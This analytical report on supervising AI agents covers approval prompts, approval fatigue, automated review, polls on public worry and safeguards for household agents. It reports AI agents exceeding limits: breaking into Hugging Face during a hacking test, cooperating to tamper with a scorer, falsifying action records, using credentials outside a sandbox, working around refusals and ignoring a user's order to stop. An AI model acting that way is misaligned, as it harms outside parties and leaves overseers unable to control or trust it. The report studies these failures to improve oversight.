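Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands and 20 of them are dangerous. The table applies the rates from Anthropic's test:

| Who decides | Share stopped | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| A person, early in a session | 17% | 16.6 |
| A person, on average | 13.6% | 17.3 |
| A person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 19.0 |
| Automated review | 89% | 2.2 |
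| Automated review and a person, either of whom can block | 89.6% | 2.1 |

The people in Yan's experiment who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, someone would spend about 22 hours on the 10,000 prompts and stop about three dangerous commands.

Automated review lets far fewer dangerous commands through, but it may also interrupt safe work. If it mistakenly blocked 1 per cent of the 9,980 safe commands, it would block about 118 commands, only 18 of them dangerous. It could instead pass those 118 to a person. If that person approved 46 per cent of the dangerous ones, the rate at which Yan's participants approved overreach, about 10 dangerous commands would run instead of two. People might refuse a dangerous command more readily than a lounge pass, so 10 may be too high.

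The example also shows why a high approval rate is poor evidence of carelessness. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of prompts, and Anthropic took this as a sign that many of them click without reading. But a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 per cent of the commands in the example, refusing only 20, while someone who approved 97 per cent would refuse 300. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence, because people often failed to refuse the commands they should have.

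### Evidence that users still supervise

People who approve fewer actions may still supervise an agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

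Anthropic concluded that experienced users change how they supervise agents rather than simply giving up supervision. This is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions would happen even if people paid no more attention than before, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer redirect the agent by denying one and have to interrupt it instead. People who liked the product enough to use it 750 times may also have differed from other users at the start.

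Most interruptions seem to have had little to do with preventing harm. In 32 per cent of cases, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. But some of the corrections may have prevented serious mistakes. An AI model sorted the interruptions into these categories.

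An interruption can also come too late. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which gives an attentive person time to correct code, but an agent can delete a folder in less than a second. But Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, so someone who notices a mistake late can usually still repair it.

The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became harder, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. These questions help when an agent is unsure what its user wants. They are much less useful against a misaligned agent, which may have no doubts about an action its user would forbid.

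People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3 per cent of single prompts. A plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they notice a danger. Researchers could hide a dangerous step in some plans, as Anthropic did with single commands, to test whether people supervise plans better.

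### Why people stop reading prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they supervise agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

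The simplest reason was the number of prompts. One interviewee said reading them all defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Pilots similarly pay less attention to a reliable automatic system, but approval fatigue can develop even if the agent is unreliable, because the prompts themselves are tedious.

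Deadlines made people less careful too. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and shipping the code unread once it passed a test. A developer who learns a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore mistake hurried approvals for consent. Salerno and colleagues warned against treating repeated approval as evidence that someone wants the agent to act automatically next time.

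In the survey, 77 per cent of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This saves effort, but it works only if people can recognise dangerous requests. A routine command to build a program can change files not listed in the prompt.

Many practitioners also interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked (69 per cent), checked the finished result (52 per cent) or set limits in advance (51 per cent). Someone who works on a copy of a project and reviews every change at the end can reasonably approve most prompts without reading them. This may explain why experienced programmers in Anthropic's data turned prompts off but still intervened. Reviewing at the end works less well if the agent can send messages or spend money, because by then it may be too late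 to object.

Salerno and colleagues recruited many of their survey respondents through professional contacts and social media. The survey relied on self-reports, so respondents may have overestimated their own attention. Seventy per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, but Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. These were different people in different conditions, so the gap is only weak evidence that programmers feel more vigilant than they are. Anthropic did not report how much control its testers thought they had, so its results don't allow a direct comparison between perceived and actual control.

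### Which controls work, and for whom

Approval prompts give users real control over actions that are infrequent and easy to understand. Most of Yan's participants refused to let the agent post about their travels, a choice that required no technical knowledge. Prompts protect programmers much less when they have to approve long streams of technical commands. Prompts also fail if the agent finds another way to get the same result. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent had stopped asking after several refusals and carried on, apparently by working around them.

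Rules that users write in advance can protect them even when they are not paying attention, if the rules determine whether an action is allowed and software outside the agent's model enforces them. An instruction to the agent gives weaker protection. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent started deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop.

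Users can also write rules that permit far more than they realise. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these users had allowed a general-purpose tool such as Python, which can run almost any program, so their rule permitted nearly everything. Some knew this and wanted the convenience, but others may have thought they were granting a narrow permission.

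Being able to undo an agent's changes gives users control without requiring them to predict every mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of flaws that could let them do so. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user was able to recover, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss. People are more likely to report bad accidents than trivial ones, so this is not the rate for all mistakes.

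Zhong and colleagues then built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the changes remained pending, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed fewer responses from users. People could still approve the final changes without reading them, and no file system can recall a password that an agent has sent to someone else.

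Automated review can stop many actions that users would miss, but much of the control belongs to the developer. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could not see into or adjust much. A developer's automated reviewer may be good at recognising commands that almost everyone would consider dangerous, but it is less suited to questions where users disagree, such as whether an agent may give their passport details to a small travel company.

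All of these controls belong to the agent's user or developer. Someone whose private message is in the user's inbox receives no prompt when the agent reads it and cannot undo the reading. A user who supervises the agent carefully may protect that person too, but only if they notice the intrusion and care enough to stop it.

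## Whether perceived risk follows the actual risk of misaligned agents

People who have no control over an agent can still press its developer or their government to make it safer. How hard they press depends partly on how dangerous they think agents are, so it matters whether they are right about the danger.

Perceived risk can match actual risk in level, so that the public is about as worried as the risk warrants; in ordering, so that people worry more about riskier systems; and in change, so that worry changes when the evidence changes.

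People can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose agent A has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a serious incident, and agent B has a 10 per cent chance. People who estimate 6 per cent for both are right on average but miss that B is riskier. People who estimate 20 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B know which agent is riskier but greatly exaggerate both risks. If B's developer then fixes a fault and cuts its risk to 1 per cent, people who still say 10 per cent were right before the fix but have missed the improvement.

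### Why there is no agreed figure for the risk

Judging whether people worry too much or too little about misaligned agents requires an estimate of the actual risk, and there is none that most specialists accept. Misalignment ranges from an agent saving an unwanted file to one helping cause human extinction, so no single rate could describe it.

To calculate the rate of smaller failures, researchers would need to know how many incidents happened and how many tasks agents performed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of incidents that METR, which evaluates AI models, documented at all the major AI companies. Researchers can't calculate a rate from that figure without a systematic log of incidents, which METR wants companies to keep. METR also wants companies to investigate the worst incidents.

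There is no record of catastrophes to count, so estimates of their risk are judgments. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) quoted one of the higher estimates, from Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI threatening humanity's existence within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

The range of plausible estimates is wide enough to change what a government should do. If the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people within a century is 5 per cent, the expected harm is 400 million deaths, or an average of 4 million a year. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, the average is 8,000 a year. Someone who considers only expected deaths would treat the first risk as one of the world's largest problems and the second as a fairly small one.

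Most polls do not ask the public for a probability either. The 73 per cent of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about human survival may include people who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 20 and people who think it nearly certain. In a late May poll, YouGov used a much stronger statement, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, and 22 per cent agreed while 50 per cent disagreed. How many Americans appear to fear for humanity's survival therefore depends on the question.

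### Comparing the public with experts

There is no agreed figure for the actual risk, so researchers often compare the public's opinions with those of experts. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US experts the same questions in 2024. Pew found the experts mainly through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences.

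| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |

The gap is large and in the same direction as in the German survey, where the public saw more risk and less benefit in AI than academics did. But the questions were about AI in general, so an expert who is excited about new medicines may still fear misaligned agents, and a lorry driver who is more concerned than excited may be thinking only of his job. The two groups agreed about control. In both, a little over half wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and a similar share worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

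*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

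By this measure, a sizeable minority of the public is more alarmed than the typical expert. The 27 per cent of US voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll presumably meant a chance well above 5 per cent. But even a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be an enormous danger, and few voters ranked AI as a leading issue. Compared with the median researcher, too many people may expect disaster and too many may give it no weight.

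### Why expert opinion is an imperfect yardstick

The researchers' answers depended heavily on small changes in wording. Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of them about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by a human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the 5 per cent median for the broader question about AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, because every catastrophe caused by a loss of control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI. If mentioning loss of control can double the estimate, the 5 per cent figure is a poor standard for judging whether the public is wrong by a factor of two.

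Forecasting a technology's effects also takes different skills from building it. Grace and colleagues asked the researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Collectively, the researchers saw an even chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. At least one of those forecasts must have been badly off. The researchers also answered in late 2023, before most of today's agents existed.

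Experts may be biased toward either underestimating or overestimating the risk. Many earn their living from AI, and people who think the technology is too dangerous may refuse to work on it. But people who expect AI to transform the world may be more drawn to the field, and they could overestimate both its promise and its dangers. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied, so the sample could also overrepresent those with strong opinions.

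Expert opinion is better evidence about the chance of misalignment than public opinion, because some experts have studied how models behave and a few have seen results that their companies keep private. But expert opinion is too imprecise to show whether the public's level of worry is right. Comparing the two would help much only if a clear majority of experts put the risk near zero or near certainty.

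### Telling a riskier agent from a safer one

Comparing the risk of two models is easier than measuring the absolute risk of either, because researchers can give both the same test. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a test in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The company had weakened the sandbox to see whether models would take advantage. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, while its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 per cent.

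These percentages apply only to tasks that tempt the model to overstep, and most tasks in ordinary use do not. If one real task in 100,000 did, the older model would overstep on about 3.9 tasks in a million and the newer one on about 0.3. These absolute numbers depend on the 1 in 100,000 figure, which is invented, but the older model would overstep about 13 times as often whatever the figure.

Part of that improvement might not carry over to real use. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Even so, a thirteenfold difference is strong evidence that two similar products can pose very different risks.

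A poll about "AI" cannot show whether people think some agents are riskier than others, because everyone has to give one answer for all AI systems, whether they follow model evaluations closely or have never heard of Mythos. To test whether people can tell which agents are riskier, researchers could ask them to rank several agents by risk and compare that ranking with the agents' measured rates of misbehaviour. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that people had the order exactly reversed.

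Perceived risk may follow actual risk only in part. People can often judge how much harm a misaligned action would do, since they know that a payment matters more than a calendar entry, but they have little evidence of how likely the agent is to take that action. Suppose one agent pays bills and has a 1 in a million chance per task of wrongly sending away $10,000, while another edits documents and has a 1 in 1,000 chance per task of causing damage that costs $50 to repair. The document editor has the higher expected loss, at 5 cents per task compared with 1 cent, but most people would probably fear the agent with access to their bank account more.

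### What people can see and what they need to know

The features that make an agent seem human are easy to notice, but they have little to do with whether it is misaligned. The features that matter most are usually hidden from its users.

| Feature | Can an ordinary user see it? | Does it affect the risk from misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or a humanlike manner | Yes | Hardly, though it may lead people to trust the agent too much |
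| A body | Yes | Not the chance of a misaligned action, but a body can injure people |
| Apparent feelings | Yes | No clear link |
| **Acting without approval** | Yes, if the user knows the settings | Yes, because fewer people can stop a bad action |
| **Access to files, accounts or machinery** | Partly | Yes, because it limits how much harm the agent can do |
| Aims learned in training | No | Yes |
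| Behaviour that changes under test | No | Yes, because it can make tests misleading |
| Failures shared by many copies | No | Yes, because one fault can affect every copy at once |

The lists overlap in the two rows in bold. People who object to an agent that acts without asking, or who hesitate to connect it to their real accounts, are responding to something that does affect the risk. In the experiments with the fictional assistant Corion, apparent autonomy also raised perceived harm more consistently than apparent feelings did, which is preferable because overlooking autonomy would be the worse mistake.

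Other visible features can make an agent seem more or less dangerous than it is. A cheerful household robot might frighten people even though its developer has trained and tested it carefully. A program that sorts invoices in the background has no voice or face, so its users may never consider that it could have aims of its own. If people rely on appearances, a developer could make a misaligned agent seem safer by giving it a plainer manner.

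Users cannot inspect what a model learned in training, and developers can do so only imperfectly. People therefore need someone else to test agents and publish comparable results, as crash testers do for cars. Without such results, a buyer who wants the safer of two agents can judge them by little except the companies' reputations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious publicly documented case of misaligned agents involved no speech, bodies or apparent feelings that the public could have observed. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company outside the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how this happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for the research organisation METR, and Greenblatt works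 for another, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages through a shared system. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

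Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of them then cooperated on ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. One agent coordinated much of this work by assigning jobs to others. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

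The agents also tried to hide what they had done. Some learned to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated.

In this case, agents knowingly exceeded their task, helped one another do so and worked to conceal it. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The case shows how the failures of many agents can be linked, since one agent's discovery soon spread to hundreds of others.

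The incident is weaker evidence that agents will pursue grand aims of their own. These agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had assigned them to work on hacking. Most of the agents it launched never joined the message board. An agent that books hotels has less opportunity and less reason to attack another company, but it could still cheat in smaller ways if it were given an impossible task and scored automatically.

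Wijk and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their investigation. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable. A small part of the communication was missing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues stated that every removal important to their conclusions was noted in the text. They also admitted that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this had influenced some of their wording, but they stood by their findings.

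### What polls found before and after the break-in

Like the accident at Three Mile Island, the break-in had high signal value, because it gave people reason to believe that advanced agents were more likely to misbehave than previously thought. If public worry follows the evidence, it should have risen between June and September.

Few polls can properly test whether perceived risk follows actual risk, because comparable data over time are rare, as Our World in Data has pointed out. Wording also has a large effect on the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when offered one. More people were negative than positive in all five, but only 9 per cent gave a positive answer in each of two surveys with a middle option. Results from polls with different answer options can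 therefore differ even if opinion has not changed.

The question pollsters repeated most often is whether AI is developing too fast. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from January, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey. YouGov asked it twice in May and early June. After the break-in, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC conducted in late September and published in October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the exact share who chose "about right" in that poll.

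| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (voters) | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | Not given | 2% | Not given |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Whether the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast had risen or fallen by September depends on which earlier poll one chooses. It was 63 per cent in Pew's February poll and 64 per cent in AP-NORC's September poll, but 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure, compared with almost none of AP-NORC's. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share appears to have fallen from 75 to 65 per cent. The Fox News poll is the closest match to AP-NORC's because it also had very few unsure answers, and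 comparing the two suggests a rise of 5 points. However, Fox News polled voters, while AP-NORC polled all adults.

A difference of a few points between polls means little. The two YouGov polls came three weeks apart, with similar questions and no break-in between them, and still differed by 6 points.

Polls that repeated the same question are better evidence. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, which the pollsters described as little changed. Reuters reported that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the question first appeared in March.

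That 3-point rise could easily be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is larger than the rise. Both polls also came after the break-in, so even a real rise would be poor evidence of the break-in's effect.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In the spring, YouGov had asked about the speed of development, so the results cannot be compared directly, even though the headline says concerns are rising.

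### Other reasons for a shift

Even a clear rise in September would not show that the break-in caused it. Earlier that month, a researcher left Anthropic because he feared that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Leaders of major AI companies were calling for slower development, and 69 per cent of respondents in the Reuters poll had followed news about this. Data centres were an issue in several important races before the November elections. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its September polling to a series of public warnings.

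Fear of job losses was also growing before the break-in. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Pew published the results in August but conducted the survey from 22 to 28 June, about two weeks before the break-in, so they cannot be a reaction to it.

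Pollsters could tell these causes apart by asking whether people had heard of the break-in and what they thought had happened. Better still, they could question the same people before and after an incident. If worry rose only among those who had heard about it, the incident would be a more likely cause than the election campaign.

The lack of a clear rise might also have innocent explanations. Someone who already thought AI was developing too fast had no stronger answer to give in September. People who already expected agents to misbehave had little to learn from the break-in. Suppose a person was 80 per cent sure that advanced agents would break rules to pass a test, and the break-in was five times as likely if that was true as if it was false. The break-in would raise the odds from 4:1 to 20:1, making the person about 95 per cent sure. A poll with three answers would not show this sensible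 update.

### Steady totals and moving groups

Over a longer period, worry about AI has not kept pace with AI's abilities. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. McClain and Park give these results for the share who were more concerned:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
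| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, and then stayed level for three years. Over those three years, AI systems went from mainly answering questions to working for hours on their own. People seem to have reacted much more to the arrival of a new technology than to later changes in what it could do.

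Although total concern held steady, between 2023 and 2026 it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups lived through the same developments in AI. Young people may worry more about starting a career, and older people may have found the tools they tried useful or harmless, but neither reason has much to do with misalignment.

Polls about extinction also suggest no lasting rise in concern over two years in which AI improved greatly. In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 US adults told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 43 per cent when YouGov repeated the question that November. YouGov (2025) found 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June.

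Liberals' and conservatives' levels of concern then diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were worried about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. As with the reversal in the two parties' confidence in AI, evidence available to everyone cannot by itself explain this divergence.

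The same split appears in opinions about speed. In YouGov's poll from late May and early June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in September, the figures were 76 per cent and 54 per cent. The gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 22, although the national totals were almost identical. The exact growth is uncertain because the polls differed in wording and may have classified independents differently. But few Republicans were unsure in the earlier poll, so the missing "not sure" answers are unlikely to explain the 12-point fall among Republicans.

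National averages can therefore make the public look indifferent when large groups have changed their minds. They can also make a rise in concern look like a response to evidence when only one party became more concerned. Liberals may have responded correctly to the break-in, but they might equally have reacted to an administration that promotes AI. A survey could help distinguish these explanations by testing whether the most worried people in each party know more about what the agents did.

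### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. If that were true, a rise in worry about extinction could hide a fall in worry about existing harm, and incidents like the break-in might leave people less alert to everyday failures.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises the results, which they published in April 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or possible benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried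 about present harms. In every group, people remained more concerned about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about catastrophe.

The experiments are strong evidence against a direct psychological trade-off, because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a participant can rate two dangers as very worrying, but newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time. Months of coverage of extinction could still push discrimination off the front page, even if no reader cares about it less.

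In this study, reading a few headlines raised participants' fear of catastrophe, although nothing about AI had changed in the meantime. Alarming headlines would presumably have a similar effect in a month when developers had made their agents safer. The public can respond to evidence about misaligned agents only after journalists, companies and campaigners have decided what to report, and a thirteenfold improvement in a sandbox test is much less likely to make the news than 700 agents attacking another company.

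## What rules and defaults for deploying agents would follow

Public worry is a poor guide to which agents are dangerous, so governments and developers need better grounds for choosing safeguards. They can consider whether a safeguard raises perceived control, actual control, both or neither. They can also consider whose control it raises, because the person who sets up an agent is often not the person harmed by its mistakes.

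Few households will check every permission before they start using an agent, so the developer's default settings will largely determine what it does without asking them.

### Ten actions for one household

Suppose a couple with a child use an agent to handle their email, travel and payments. The table sorts ten of the agent's actions, with invented weekly counts.

| Action | Times a week | Can the household undo it? | Possible cost to the household | Effect on others | Ask first? |
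|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and label an email | 150 | The label, but not the reading | Low | The agent sees what senders wrote in private | No |
| Archive a newsletter | 40 | Yes | None | None | No |
| Search for trains and hotels | 30 | Nothing to undo | None | Hardly any | No |
| Add an event to the family calendar | 12 | Yes | Low | Relatives may rely on it | No |
| Pay a regular bill within an agreed limit | 4 | Rarely | Small and expected | The payee expects the money | No |
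| Reserve a room with free cancellation | 2 | Yes, until the deadline | Low | The hotel holds a room | No |
| Send an email | 20 | No | Varies | The recipient may act on it | Yes |
| Pay a new person or company | 2 | Rarely | High | Usually little | Yes |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 1 | No | High | Usually little | Yes |
| Send a relative's passport details to a travel company | 1 | No | High | The relative loses some privacy | Yes |

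The household receives 262 prompts a week if the agent asks before every action, but only 24 if it asks just before the last four kinds of action, a fall of 91 per cent. At eight seconds each, roughly the pace in Yan's experiment, the household spends about three minutes a week on prompts instead of 35.

Emails account for 20 of the remaining 24 prompts. The agent could hold emails to regular contacts for ten minutes, then send them unless the household cancels, instead of asking first. If 15 of the 20 emails go to regular contacts, the prompts fall to nine a week.

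Asking for approval less often leaves six kinds of action unchecked, so it makes the household safer only if people pay more attention to the remaining prompts. In Anthropic's test, the share of dangerous commands that people stopped fell from about 17 per cent to 5 per cent as prompts accumulated. If the household's attention fell in the same way, people would stop more unwanted actions with 24 prompts than with 262, as long as more than 29 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.17) of those actions were of the four kinds that need approval. Those four kinds would also cause most of the serious losses. But Anthropic's figures came from programmers working through single sessions, and a family answering a few prompts a day might do much better or worse.

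Sorting actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. An agent that may pay up to $50 without asking could spend $1,000 in twenty payments, so the household needs a weekly limit as well. Personal details need particular care because nobody can take them back once they are shared. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 *Guardian* report that Meta's agent had given out a user's home address without permission and that a buyer went to his house.

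Some companies already sort actions in this way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos scored requests to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It takes no action on the riskiest 10 per cent, such as security changes. A reviewer checks a sample of the automatic cases every two weeks.

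Dayos counted every action in the first group as reversible, which seems too generous. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change the password again, but the impostor may already have copied the files. IMDA reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate.

### Nine safeguards compared

The table below shows how nine safeguards affect each kind of control. The last column names the views of public alarm that most strongly support each safeguard: that dread contains information, that governments should count harms, that trust and values matter most, or that complacency is the larger danger. Researchers have not tested all nine safeguards on the same people, so several entries are judgements.

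| Safeguard | Perceived control | Actual control | Strongest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Raises it | Raises it when prompts are few, but much less when there are hundreds | Dread as information, in part |
| Approval only for irreversible or costly actions | Raises it | Raises it | All four |
| Automated review | Little change | Raises it | Counting harms; complacency |
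| A working stop control | Raises it | Raises it if someone notices the problem in time | Dread as information; counting harms |
| Undo | Probably raises it | Raises it, except for information already sent | Counting harms; complacency |
| Notice to people affected | Could raise or lower it | Little change | Dread as information; trust and values |
| A right to refuse | Raises it | Raises it for people with a usable alternative | Dread as information; trust and values |
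| Outside inspection | Little change | Raises it if the developer must fix what inspectors find | All four |
| Disclosure of incidents | May lower it at first | Raises it later, if developers learn from the reports | All four |

**Approval.** The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and found that about eight in ten preferred an agent that asked for permission in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if it was slower. This result doesn't support requiring approval for low-stakes actions such as archiving a newsletter. Those who think dread contains information will want people to have a say over serious risks, but 262 prompts a week are a poor way to provide it.

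Requiring approval only for irreversible or costly actions fits all four views better. Users give consent where it matters most, without spending much time or attention on other prompts. People with different values can also choose different thresholds for requiring approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users always allow, always block or require approval for each kind of action. For example, someone might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for invitations.

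The wording and duration of an approval matter too. IMDA describes a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that reads files without asking but needs approval to change them. That approval expires at the end of the session. The agent explains complicated commands in plain language and can ask again about an approved command if a new version looks suspicious.

**Automated review** can catch actions that a tired person would miss, which appeals to people who focus on reducing harm and to those who worry about complacency. Users may hardly notice it, so it does little for their sense of control. People who prioritize trust may object that the developer is checking its own product. A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent may also make the same mistakes, which is a reason to use a different one.

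A reviewer could also learn what a particular person would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. Their model predicted new decisions from each person's earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1 per cent of the time overall and 94.4 per cent of the time for its most confident predictions. With no record of the person's choices, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent.

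At 85.1 per cent accuracy, about 15 of every 100 decisions would still be wrong, and wrongly sharing data can be worse than wrongly withholding it. If the model wrongly withholds a home address, the household has to answer another prompt, but if it wrongly shares a medical record, nobody can undo the mistake. An agent could use the model's predictions for ordinary data and still ask before sharing anything sensitive.

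**Stopping an agent.** A stop button may reassure people more than it protects them, because it does nothing until someone presses it. It also has to cut off the agent's access to accounts and files, because telling an agent to stop is not enough. One researcher's agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. If an agent has cancelled a family's train tickets but not yet bought new ones, stopping it leaves them without a way home, so it should buy the new tickets before cancelling the old ones.

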